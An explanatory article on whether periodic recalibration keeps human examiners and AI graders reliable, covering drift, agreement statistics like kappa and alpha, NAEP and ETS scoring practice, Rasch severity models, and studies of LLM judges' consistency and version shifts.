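# Whether periodic recalibration keeps human and automated graders reliable

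## Graders, reference standards and the meaning of recalibration

Recalibration means checking a grader at intervals against work whose correct score is already settled, and then acting on the result. A grader is any person or system that assigns scores, labels or preferences to work: a school examiner, a psychiatrist rating symptoms in a drug trial, a contractor comparing chatbot answers, or a language model marking the output of another model. The settled scores, which usually come from a panel of experts, form the reference standard. (Forecasters use "calibration" for something else, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen.)

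Suppose an examiner gives the same essay 4 points out of 6 in January and 3 in June. The examiner may have become stricter. The examination board may have rewritten its scoring guide in April, so that 3 is now the right score. Or both the examiner's strictness and the guide may have stayed the same, and the examiner, unsure between 3 and 4 each time, chose differently. One essay is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and each calls for a different response.

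Changes of this kind can be large. United Press Association's *Chance of Pass*, a newspaper report from the 1930s, describes a test that Sir Philip Hartog organised in Britain. Fourteen experienced examiners marked 15 school certificate scripts twice, 12 to 19 months apart, and changed the verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases, or 44 percent. The examining authority had originally given all 15 scripts the same moderate mark, so many of them may have been close to a boundary, where a small difference in marks changes the verdict. The count also doesn't show whether the examiners had become consistently stricter or more lenient, or had varied in both directions.

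### Drift, inconsistency and accuracy

Drift is a systematic change over time in how a grader scores the same work. Random inconsistency has no direction. Bramley (2007), in *Quantifying marker agreement*, calls it "erraticism": the variation within one marker who meets the same response repeatedly. Severity is how low or high a grader scores on average, compared with the reference standard or with other graders. An invented example shows why the difference matters. In January, graders A and B both averaged 3.6 on these five essays. In June they score them again:

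| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Grader A, June | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Grader B, June | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 |

Grader A has become more severe and now scores every essay one point too low, so adding one point to each score would correct them all. Grader B's scores are right on average but wrong on four essays out of five, and adding the same number of points to every score would not help.

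Agreement is how closely two sets of scores for the same work match, whoever produced them. Accuracy is agreement with the reference standard. Reliability is how consistent the scores would be if the same grader, or another qualified one, graded the work again. A grader can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, a grader who has been one point too harsh for years may be highly reliable but inaccurate.

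Meadows and Billington (2005) explain in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* that classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error. Random errors tend to cancel over many essays, but a drifted grader's errors go in the same direction and accumulate. Meadows and Billington also list sources of unreliability outside grading, such as the choice of questions and the candidate's health on the day, which recalibrating graders does not affect.

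A measure of grading accuracy is only as good as the reference standard it uses. Bramley accepts the term "accuracy" for questions worth up to about three marks with a fairly objective mark scheme, where a senior examiner's mark can be treated as correct. For essays worth ten marks or more, he prefers "agreement", because the senior examiner's mark may carry more weight than a team member's without being the correct mark.

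### Where each kind of grader gets its standard

Examiners work from a rubric, a written description of what each score requires, and from sample responses that experts have already scored. In its *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, requires several content experts to reach a true consensus on each of those sample scores. Clinical raters learn in much the same way, typically from recorded patient interviews instead of essays.

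Labellers are people who tag or compare data for training and testing AI systems. They usually receive written guidelines and perhaps some practice items with known answers. When they judge which of two chatbot responses is better, there may be no settled answer to check against, and the project can then check little besides whether its labellers agree with each other.

Older AI graders, known as automated essay engines, measure features of a text, such as its organisation or grammatical errors, and combine them using weights that developers fit to human scores. ETS wrote in 2021 that it built and evaluated all its engines by how well they predicted human ratings. Newer AI graders are language models that follow a prompt containing the rubric and sometimes a few scored examples. Their standard comes from that prompt and from whatever idea of quality they picked up in training. In *Validity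 Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) write that these models appeal partly because they save the labour of handcrafting features.

Developers train a reward model on preference labels, then use its scores to train another model, called the policy. The reward model has no rubric; its standard is whatever pattern those labels contained when the developers collected them.

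An automated scoring model, as ETS points out, gives identical responses identical scores as long as nobody changes the model, whereas human graders may not. This holds for software the user controls, but a company that hosts a language model can update it, and a colleague can edit the prompt. A frozen grader does not drift, but it can still lose accuracy when the work it grades changes. Regrading January's essay in June would not reveal this problem, because the essay would get the same score. ETS warns about responses unlike any in the data that developers used to build the engine. Reward models routinely score such responses, because training deliberately changes what the policy writes.

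### One grader or the whole pool

If one examiner in a team of ten becomes harsher, that examiner's scores stop matching the others', but if all ten become harsher together, their scores still match. McClellan (2010) notes in *Constructed-Response Scoring* that in double scoring, where two graders score the same response independently, both can agree and be wrong in the same way. Double scoring therefore detects an individual's drift but can miss drift shared by the whole pool.

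A grader pool's scoring can shift for reasons specific to the pool. McClellan names changes in training materials, in training emphasis, and in who does the scoring. A change of staff can shift the pool's average even if no individual grader has changed. ETS adds the experience a pool gains as it works.

Only a comparison with something outside the current pool can reveal this kind of drift. Graders can periodically rescore an anchor item, which is a piece of work with a fixed reference score, or they can rescore a larger sample of old responses. In one of ETS's case studies, staff computed the pool's accuracy every month and compared it with the range of the previous two years. They would also have investigated if accuracy had steadily risen or fallen over several months, even within that range.

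### A scoring operation from training to removal

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is the American government's programme for testing samples of school pupils. Its 2022 mathematics assessment had 128 scorers for about 2.06 million written responses, or about 16,000 each. Scorers usually work in teams of 10 to 12 under a supervisor and a trainer.

NAEP trains a team on one question at a time, and the team scores every response to that question before moving to the next. Trainers and supervisors record each scoring decision and any refinement of the scoring guide so that a later team can learn the question the same way.

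Every scorer then takes a qualifying test alone before starting on long written answers and some of the more complex short ones. According to NAEP's *Qualifying Sets* (2008), the test consists of two sets of 10 to 12 responses. Scorers must match the assigned score exactly on 90 percent of them for a 2-point question, 80 percent for a 3-point question and 70 percent for questions with four to six points. A scorer who falls short may get more training, leave the team or score on probation. McClellan describes a stricter rule, under which a scorer who fails twice may not score for that shift.

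During scoring, the team periodically scores a calibration set, a group of anchor items that everyone scores before or between working sessions. According to NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007), a set usually holds five to ten responses, and a team generally scores a set at the start of a shift and after any break longer than fifteen minutes. The supervisor then checks how reliably the team scored it. The stated purpose is to refresh training and avoid drift. NAEP's *Calibration* (2008) calls for about 10 to 20 papers after any sustained break or whenever the trainer sees a need. These are small samples for measuring a grader's reliability. In a set of ten, each response accounts for ten percentage points of a grader's exact agreement, so the exercise probably refreshes training better than it measures reliability.

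Where the calibration set comes from matters more than its size. For new questions in the 2007 procedure, the supervisor chooses from a pool of 300 responses the team has already scored, picking ones the supervisor judges were scored correctly. If the supervisor's standard has shifted along with the team's, the calibration set reflects the same shift and everyone passes. Questions reused from earlier years are safer because NAEP calibrates scorers on old responses with the scores given at the time.

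Another weakness of calibration sets is that graders know they are being tested. Seeded items avoid this because they are anchor items hidden among ordinary work. Examination boards call them validity responses. ETS's two case studies used one in roughly every 20 responses for an experienced, stable pool of graders, and one in 10 for a pool that scored only intermittently. McClellan notes that experts choose clear examples of each score, so seeded items provide little information about how graders score borderline work, where their scores can presumably vary most.

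Supervisors also check graders by rereading some of the responses they have scored. NAEP's *Backreading* (2008) sets a target of at least 5 percent of all scorers' work each day, starting with those who struggled in training. If several scorers need the same correction, it is best for the supervisor to stop scoring and retrain the group. A second reading covers ordinary and borderline responses as well as clear ones, but ETS cautions that it compares the grader's score with a single supervisor's, not with a consensus score.

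When the checks find a problem, the scoring leader discusses it with the grader and has more of the grader's responses scored a second time. If the problem persists, the programme can remove the grader, cancel every score that person gave and have other graders rescore the responses. McClellan describes this as costly, and scoring leaders do it only after consulting the assessment team.

### Four actions under one name

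People use "recalibration" for at least four different actions that can follow a failed check.

Retraining is meant to change the grader. A human grader goes back over the rubric and the scored samples, while an AI grader may be given a rewritten prompt or further training on scored examples.

Adjusting changes the scores rather than the grader. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes the simplest version. A second group of graders rescores a representative sample of responses from an earlier administration, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the size of the correction. If the new group averages 0.2 points lower, every new score rises by 0.2. This would correct grader A's scores in the table above but not grader B's. It also makes the two groups' scores comparable without making either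 group accurate. The Center for Assessment notes that the method typically works the same way regardless of which group scored more accurately, so it can carry the earlier group's errors into the new scores.

Replacing the grader means dismissing an examiner or switching to another model. The new grader has its own severity, which somebody has to measure. Retraining a reward model is close to replacing it, because training on new labels produces a model that may score all the old work differently.

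Revising the standard changes the reference scores themselves, which is sometimes plainly right. McClellan gives the example of Pluto. When astronomers changed the definition of a planet, some correct answers became incorrect and vice versa. ETS recommends regular review of anchor items and their scores. In one case study, staff flagged an item if fewer than 60 percent of graders matched its reference score exactly or if at least 3 percent missed it by a wide margin. An expert then decided whether the reference score was correct. NAEP, which exists largely to report trends, rarely changes a scoring guide after its first operational use.

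Revision is the risky one of the four because the evidence for it looks the same as the evidence for drift. If most graders miss the reference score on an anchor item, the score may be wrong, or the graders may have drifted together. A reviewer who has drifted with them will be inclined to conclude that the item is faulty and retire it, which removes the best sign of drift. ETS partly guards against this by not dropping items because of poor statistics alone.

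The question of whether recalibration works therefore has three parts. Does it restore accuracy, or only agreement between graders? Does any gain last for an afternoon, a marking season, or until the policy has learned to write differently? How often is the check worth the effort? Seeding one response in 20 takes about 5 percent of a grader's effort, and one in 10 takes twice that, not counting the time of supervisors and of the experts who set the reference scores. NAEP gives no measurements to support its fifteen-minute figure, and ETS asks testing programmes to collect evidence on how often graders should requalify, but only "when possible".

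## Measures of agreement and what they miss

A programme that checks a grader has to reduce two columns of scores to a single number, and the measure it chooses determines which faults it can find. To illustrate, the table compares the June scores of Graders A and B, from the invented example, with the reference scores.

| Measure | Grader A (always one point low) | Grader B (right on average, erratic) |
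|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Mean difference from the reference | −1.0 | 0.0 |

Five essays are far too few for a real check, but the pattern doesn't depend on how many essays there are. A and B need different remedies, yet three of the measures give them the same result.

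### Matches and chance

Exact agreement is the number of identical scores divided by the number of items. It is easy to explain and works fairly well when all scores are about equally common. Otherwise, it can make a careless grader look reliable. If 90 of 100 answers deserve a pass, a grader who passes every answer without reading it agrees with the reference standard 90 percent of the time.

Adjacent agreement counts two scores as agreeing if they are at most one point apart. It suits long scales, where one point matters little. On a four-point scale it is very easy to achieve, because a grader who gives every essay a 2 is within one point on every essay that deserves a 1, 2 or 3.

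Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for the matches that two graders would get by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the exact agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned their usual mix of scores at random. Multiplying the two graders' shares for each score and adding the products gives pₑ. If both pass half of the answers, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa suits categories without an order, such as diagnoses, but on an ordered scale it counts a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one.

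Weighted kappa fixes that by counting larger disagreements more heavily:

κ(weighted) = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

In weighted kappa, Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that one grader scored i and the other scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weight wᵢⱼ is the distance between the two scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). Weighted kappa suits essay scoring, but as the table shows, it measures how far apart the scores are, not whether the errors all go in the same direction.

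Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, with missing scores and with most kinds of scale:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For numerical scores from two graders, Dₒ is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same item. Dₑ is the average squared difference between all pairs of scores in the data set, regardless of item. Alpha is useful when graders each see a different part of the work. It has the same limitation as weighted kappa, and because it pools everyone's scores, it doesn't show which grader scores differently from the others.

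### Spread, order and severity

The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. It has two main forms, and they differ in one term:

Consistency = V(work) / (V(work) + V(error))

Absolute agreement = V(work) / (V(work) + V(graders) + V(error))

V stands for variance, and V(graders) is the variance due to differences in severity. The consistency form leaves severity out, so grader A gets a perfect 1.00. The consistency form is the right choice when only the order of candidates matters and one grader scores them all. If candidates have different graders, or if a fixed score decides who passes, severity matters and the absolute form is the right choice. Both forms give higher values when the sample of work is more varied, even if the graders are no better.

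Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, writes that many studies use incorrect procedures or don't report enough for readers to interpret the results. An intraclass correlation reported without its form is hard to interpret, since the same ten numbers give grader A both 1.00 and 0.72.

Rank correlation measures only how similarly two graders order the items. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. It is useful for comparing graders who use different scales, but a grader can become far harsher without changing it, as long as the order of the items stays the same.

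The mean difference from the reference is the grader's average score minus the average reference score for the same items. It measures severity directly and gives the size of the correction. It can't detect grader B's errors, because they cancel out. Reporting it together with the consistency correlation would distinguish the two graders, while either measure alone would miss one grader's errors.

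### Two graders who drift together

The larger problem is choosing what to compare the grader with. Suppose graders C and D both mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail in month 1, and a different 100 in month 6. In each set, 50 answers deserve a pass. In month 1, each grader passes 45 of the deserving answers and 5 of the others. By month 6, both have become lenient, and each passes 48 of the deserving answers and 22 of the others.

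| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers each grader passes | 50 | 70 |
| Answers both pass | 45 | 66 |
| Answers both fail | 45 | 26 |
| Agreement between C and D | 90% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 58% |
| **Kappa between C and D** | **0.80** | **0.81** |
| Agreement of each with the reference | 90% | 76% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 50% |
| **Kappa of each against the reference** | **0.80** | **0.52** |

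C and D each now make 24 errors instead of 10, but anyone who looked only at double scoring would conclude that they had improved slightly. Many programmes send disagreements to a third reader, but that wouldn't help much here, because they disagree on only 8 answers. Both pass the same 18 or more answers that should fail, and nobody would look at those again. Psychologists have produced shared drift of this kind in experiments on trained observers.

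There is some evidence on the other side. Wind (2012), in *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment*, compared 20 working graders' scores with those of an expert committee on 365 essays from a high-school writing test in Georgia, in the United States. She found that measures of agreement among the graders gave information about each one comparable to direct measures of accuracy. This is useful for programmes that can't afford many expert scores, and it makes sense when most graders are sound, because the few inaccurate ones then stand out. Agreement measures don't help with C and D, where there is no sound majority.

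### How many items a check needs

Even a comparison with the right standard can miss drift if it uses too few items. A simple approximation for the standard error of kappa, treating chance agreement as known, is:

SE(κ) ≈ √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n) / (1 − pₑ)

With 50 items, 90 percent agreement and 50 percent agreement expected by chance, kappa is 0.80 and its standard error is 0.085. The 95 percent interval is about plus or minus 0.17, or roughly 0.63 to 0.97, so a fall to 0.70 could not be distinguished from sampling error. For ten items, the size of many NAEP calibration sets, the same formula gives plus or minus 0.37, and the approximation itself is poor with so few items.

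Detecting a fall in kappa is harder than measuring kappa once, because both checks have sampling error. If the two checks used different items, a programme would need about 680 items in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.70. At one seeded item in 20, the rate ETS used for an experienced pool, a grader would have to score about 13,600 responses to see 680 seeded items. NAEP's mathematics scorers averaged about 16,000 responses each in 2022, so a programme like that could make this comparison for an individual grader roughly once a season.

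The mean difference can be better than kappa for detecting a change in severity. With 50 items at each check, C's fall in kappa from 0.80 to 0.52 would be just short of statistical significance, at 0.28, give or take 0.29. On the same items, C's pass rate would move from level with the reference to 20 percentage points above it, give or take 15. A programme worried about drift that can check only a few items should probably look at the mean difference first.

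### Why no fixed threshold works

Kappa also moves when the graders haven't changed and the work has. Take a grader who correctly judges 90 percent of the answers that deserve a pass and 90 percent of those that don't:

| Share of answers that deserve a pass | Agreement with the reference | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 76% | 0.59 |
| 95% | 90% | 82% | 0.43 |

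When nearly everything passes, two graders would agree on most of it by chance, which leaves less room for agreement above chance, so each error lowers kappa more. The grader in the table is equally good in all three rows. Kappa's dependence on the pass rate is a particular problem for periodic checks. If candidates do better in June than in January, kappa on ordinary work can fall even though the grader hasn't drifted. The same grader can also get a much higher kappa on a calibration set with equal numbers of passes and fails than on ordinary work.

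*The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) lists two other influences on kappa: bias, which is a difference in how often the graders give each score, and ratings that aren't independent of each other. Unexpectedly, more bias can raise kappa. Suppose two pairs of graders each agree on 60 percent of answers. In the first pair, one grader passes 60 percent and the other 70 percent, and kappa is 0.13. In the second pair, the pass rates are 60 and 30 percent, and kappa is 0.26. The second pair has the higher kappa, despite differing more in severity, because its graders would agree less often by chance.

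The number of possible scores also affects kappa, even when graders are equally accurate. If two graders are each right 85 percent of the time, every score is equally common, and errors fall evenly on the other scores, kappa is 0.49 on a two-point scale and 0.66 on a five-point scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappas across studies.

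Researchers usually compare kappa values using labels that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of research on how far readers of medical images agree, found that most of the studies it covered use these labels. Landis and Koch described the labels as arbitrary benchmarks for the example in their paper.

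For Krippendorff's alpha and several similar measures, 0.8 is usually considered good and 0.667 enough for tentative conclusions. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) tested how much error evaluators could make in one real task and still reach 0.8. Three experts timed events in a video of a person moving blocks from one side of a box to the other, and the researchers averaged their 300 timings to make a reference standard. They then simulated 49 kinds of evaluator by adding different amounts of systematic and random error to those timings, from none up to about 0.2 seconds, and ran each simulation 100 times.

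Beckler and colleagues wanted to measure the total time for 50 of the fastest movements. Some simulated evaluators were off by as much as 39 percent, yet the lowest alpha among all 4,900 runs was 0.854, so all of them would have passed the 0.8 rule. Keeping the error to 12 percent or less required a threshold of 0.985. When the researchers applied this threshold to five newly trained human evaluators, all of whom had an alpha above 0.9, they rejected one whose error was relatively high.

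Systematic error correlated almost perfectly with error in the total (0.997), while random error had no detectable relationship with it, because random errors cancel in a sum. Both kinds lower alpha, so an evaluator with a tolerable alpha could be harmlessly erratic or seriously biased, and alpha alone wouldn't show which. The figure of 0.985 is specific to this task and shouldn't be applied to others, any more than 0.8 should. It is safer to reuse the method, which is to decide how much error in the final result is acceptable and then simulate which value of the measure keeps error within that limit.

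### A model with severity in it

Agreement measures summarise a grader's scores after the fact. The many-facet Rasch model instead tries to explain each score by the candidate's ability, the difficulty of the question and the severity of the grader. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, sets out several versions that allow for change over time. The simplest is equivalent to:

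ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = 1.7 × (θⱼ − βᵢ − βᵣ − βₜ − dₖ)

The left side is the log of the odds that a response gets score k rather than the score just below it. On the right, θⱼ is the ability of candidate j, βᵢ the difficulty of question i, βᵣ the severity of grader r, βₜ the average severity of all graders in period t, and dₖ the extra difficulty of reaching score k. The 1.7 only sets the scale. If severity rises by 0.5, the odds of getting any given score rather than the one just below it fall by a little more than half.

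The term βₜ shifts every grader's severity by the same amount, so this version can't show that one grader has become harsher while another has stayed the same. A second version replaces βᵣ + βₜ with a single term, βᵣₜ, the severity of grader r in period t. This allows each grader's severity to change separately, but each value is then estimated from much less data.

Uto's own version assumes that a grader's severity in one period is probably close to what it was in the period before:

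βᵣₜ ~ Normal(βᵣ,ₜ₋₁, σᵣ)

The larger σᵣ is, the more a grader drifts. In simulations where two graders scored each candidate, this assumption reduced the typical error in estimated severity from 0.40 to 0.28, on a scale where candidates' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Uto generated the simulated scores from the same model, which favours the model, and an error of 0.28 is still large enough to hide modest drift. The user has to specify beforehand how much drift to expect. When Uto set this very low, the model smoothed away real changes, and when he set it high, steady graders appeared to fluctuate.

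Graders can change in more than their severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, applied Rasch measures to the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American pupils take for college credit. Some graders' accuracy changed significantly as the scoring went on, while others changed how they used the points of the scale. A grader who starts giving more middle scores becomes more lenient on weak essays and harsher on strong ones, and a single severity term can miss this because the two changes can cancel out.

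The model has the same weakness as double scoring. If the severity of every grader in June and the ability of every candidate they graded that month both increase by 1, every probability in the model stays the same. So if scores fall in June, the scores alone can't show whether the graders became harsher or that month's candidates were weaker. An analyst can get an answer by assuming that each month's candidates are equally able on average, but the answer then depends on that assumption. Anchor items can distinguish the two explanations because their quality is the same in both months. The same limit applies when researchers use Rasch models to correct the preference labels that people give to AI outputs.

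### Consistent and wrong: a test of AI graders

AI graders make the gap between reliability and accuracy easy to see, because researchers can run them thousands of times on the same work. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. Each model read two answers to a prompt and chose the better one. The pairs came from three collections:

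- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human experts' preferences, including ties.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is already marked as the better.

To measure agreement, the researchers had each model judge every pair once and compared its choice with the reference. To measure consistency, they had 17 of the models judge the MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times. To measure bias, they had all 21 models judge the MT-Bench pairs in both orders and recorded how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. They also found almost no preference for longer answers under the one set of instructions they used.

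Two models were extremely consistent but clearly biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992, and also the highest position bias, 0.192. Ignoring ties, one position won about 69 percent of the time when it should have won 50. On JudgeBench, the model changed its choice in 37 percent of pairs when the answers swapped places, and its kappa against the correct answers was only 0.29. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern more mildly, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. High consistency doesn't imply bias, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a reliability of 0.958 and a bias of 0.004. But a periodic check that reruns an AI grader on old work can find it stable even if it has been wrong in the same way all along.

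Performance on one collection was a poor guide to performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, partly because MT-Bench measures human preference and JudgeBench measures correctness, and probably partly because of noise. Neighbouring models on MT-Bench were on average 0.6 points of kappa apart (on a scale where 100 is perfect), while the sampling formula above gives each model a margin of about 3 points. The models judged the same pairs, which makes them easier to compare than that margin suggests, but Norman and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so the order in the middle of the table means little.

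Their main finding needs more caution. On MT-Bench, the models matched the human choice 79 to 85 percent of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement, which can't account for all of it. If chance agreement is about one third, as they say, a model with 85 percent agreement should have a kappa of about 0.78, but they report 0.48. The most likely explanation is that their percentages leave out pairs the humans called a tie, while their kappas seem to include them. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when in Cohen's formula balanced labels lower it. Both measures are informative, but the difference between them probably reflects the treatment of ties as well as chance.

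Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying an AI grader report kappa or alpha, swap the order of the answers, repeat each judgment at least three times and use at least two different collections. They would also distrust any grader with a reliability above 0.95 until its position bias proves to be below 0.10, though they justify these two cut-offs no better than others have justified 0.8. All of these steps come before deployment. Their study lasted five weeks, and they note that providers sometimes change hosted models without announcing it, so a model that passed in April could behave differently under the same name in October.

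## What recalibration can correct in theory

If an AI grader or a human examiner scores differently in October than in April, the grader may have changed in several ways at once. A programme can undo some of these changes by adding the same number to every score, but no adjustment to the scores will remove the others. Zhang and Yang (2026) set out a model that separates these changes in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They wrote it for AI graders whose developers replace one version with the next, but the algebra applies to any grader.

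### Origin, order and resolution

In the model, grader v gives a piece of work x the score

sᵥ(x) = gᵥ(wᵥ · z(x) + bᵥ)

Here z(x) lists judgments of the work on separate criteria, such as argument and style. The weights wᵥ set how much each criterion counts, and wᵥ · z(x) is the weighted total. The offset bᵥ raises or lowers that total by the same amount for all work. The function gᵥ turns the result into a point on the scale and is always increasing, so a higher total gets a higher score.

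A change in the offset moves the origin of the scale. A change in the relative weights alters the order in which the grader ranks the work. If gᵥ becomes nearly flat, the grader loses resolution, the ability to tell good work from bad. In this invented example, argument originally counts for three quarters of the score and style for one quarter:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
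| Argument | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Style | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Original score** | **5** | **3** | **2** |
| After an origin change (offset falls by 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| After an order change (weights swap) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| After a loss of resolution | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding one point to every score fully corrects the origin change. Adding a constant cannot correct a bend in gᵥ, such as the changed use of the scale that Myford and Wolfe found. A table that converts current scores to reference scores can correct it, as long as the grader still ranks the work in the same order and no two reference scores have merged into one current score.

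Adjusting the scores cannot fully correct the change in order. Essays 1 and 2 both now get a 3, but they deserve a 5 and a 3. Any adjustment uses only the current score, so it must give both essays the same result, which is wrong for at least one of them. Essay 3 has also moved from last place to first, and shifting every score by the same number of points leaves it there.

This happens whenever the weights change relative to one another. Some trade between criteria then leaves the old total unchanged and raises the new one. In the example, an essay that loses one point for argument and gains three for style keeps its old score (−0.75 + 0.75 = 0) and gains two points under the new weights (−0.25 + 2.25 = 2). If both sets of weights rank two essays the same way, making this trade often enough in the weaker essay will move it ahead under the new weights while it still trails under the old.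 Zhang and Yang prove that if the work is varied enough, such reversals must occur, so no adjustment that preserves the grader's new order can restore the old order. If all the weights grow or shrink by the same factor, the order stays the same and a suitable adjustment exists.

Recalibration has almost nothing to adjust once a grader has lost resolution. The third grader's scores before rounding might have been 3.2, 3.0 and 2.9, and stretching those differences tenfold would restore the originals. But stretching would also multiply the grader's random errors by ten, and if the grader reports only whole points, all three scores become 3, with no differences to stretch.

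Zhang and Yang therefore recommend adjusting the scores after an origin change, grading the work again (or keeping the old grader) after an order change, and withdrawing a grader that has lost resolution. They found an example of each kind of change among three updates to real models.

How much an order change matters depends on how the scores are used. A programme that reports only a group's average can still correct that average if its anchor items resemble the group's work. But when a programme selects the best 30 percent and one grader scores everything, an order change alters who is selected, and correcting the origin can't reverse that.

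The model leaves out random inconsistency, such as that of grader B in the earlier example. No adjustment removes that either, but averaging several gradings reduces it. Averaging doesn't restore the old weights. To distinguish random inconsistency from a change in weights, a programme can have the same grader score the same set of work twice and check whether the ranking differs more between the old and new versions than between those two passes. Zhang and Yang also assume that both versions judge the criteria identically. They found signs that this was often false, because the old and new versions frequently cited different defects in the same work. A grader that reads the work differently is even harder to correct with an adjustment.

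### When an adjustment helps

Even a pure origin change isn't always worth correcting, because the programme has to estimate its size from a limited number of anchor items. Let d be the grader's true average error in severity, and s the standard deviation of the grader's errors on individual items around that average. The average error on n anchor items estimates d with variance s²/n.

Without a correction, the squared error in severity is d². After the programme subtracts its estimate, only the estimation error is left, with an average square of s²/n. Correcting therefore lowers the mean squared error only if

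d > s / √n

The grader's inconsistency from item to item adds the same amount in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If s is 0.6 points, the threshold is 0.19 points with 10 anchor items and 0.09 with 40. If an examiner is 0.1 points too harsh, a full correction based on 10 anchor items would typically leave them 0.19 points too harsh or too lenient, which is worse than no correction.

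Longford (1996), in *Adjustment for Reader Rating Behavior in the Test of Written English*, found this pattern in real examination data from 1994. Adjusting for differences between readers reduced the mean squared error for all essays except those from readers with small workloads. The result assumes that essay quality was unrelated to which reader got the essay, because a reader given weak essays would otherwise look severe.

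The difficulty in applying the threshold is that nobody knows d. Using the estimate in its place doesn't work well, since a grader with no severity error at all will appear to exceed the threshold in about one check out of three. It is better to correct by only part of the estimate. Longford (1993), in *Reliability of Essay Rating and Score Adjustment*, derived estimators of readers' severity that minimise mean squared error. In the simplest case, if graders' severity errors average zero and have a standard deviation of D, the best share of the estimate to correct is

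D² / (D² + s²/n)

With D at 0.2, s at 0.6 and 10 anchor items, that share is 53 percent. The typical remaining error is then 0.14 points, compared with 0.20 with no correction and 0.19 with a full one. The programme needs a good estimate of D, which it can get only from many graders or past sessions. Longford's readers varied by similar amounts from one 1994 administration to the next, which would make such an estimate feasible.

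Test developers face the same problem when they adjust for differences in difficulty between two versions of a test. *An Alternative to Equating With Small Samples* (2006) examined a "synthetic" adjustment, a compromise between the usual correction and none, and found that it might be better when samples are neither large nor representative. A later study by Kim, von Davier and Haberman, listed in the National Council on Measurement in Education's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), tested the idea on samples of only 19 to 70 from a licensing examination. The versions differed markedly in difficulty, so leaving scores alone produced substantial bias, and the compromise did worse than the other linear methods. This is the result expected from the threshold, since a full correction is worthwhile even with few data when d is large.

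All of these formulas assume that anchor items resemble ordinary work. Zhang and Yang estimated a constant shift from 40 anchor items and used it to predict a new version's scores on other work. The average error rose from 0.83 to 0.87 points for one model update and from 1.01 to 1.20 for another. In the second case, severity changed nearly three times as much on the anchor items as on ordinary work. Adding more anchor items of the same kind would have given a more precise estimate of the shift on those items, not of the shift on ordinary work.

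Pass-or-fail grading needs a different correction because a grader can make errors in both directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that medical statisticians developed for imperfect diagnostic tests. If an AI grader passes a share p of the answers, and correctly judges a share q₁ of the right answers and q₀ of the wrong ones, the corrected share of right answers is

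θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For example, if a grader with a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.7 passes 60 percent of answers, the formula estimates that 50 percent are right. It corrects the overall pass rate but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong.

The correction's denominator reflects how well the grader discriminates. If q₀ and q₁ are both 0.9, the denominator is 0.8, and any sampling error in p grows by a quarter. If both are 0.55, the error grows tenfold. If both are 0.5, the grader is guessing and the denominator is zero, so no correction exists. This is the same loss of resolution described earlier.

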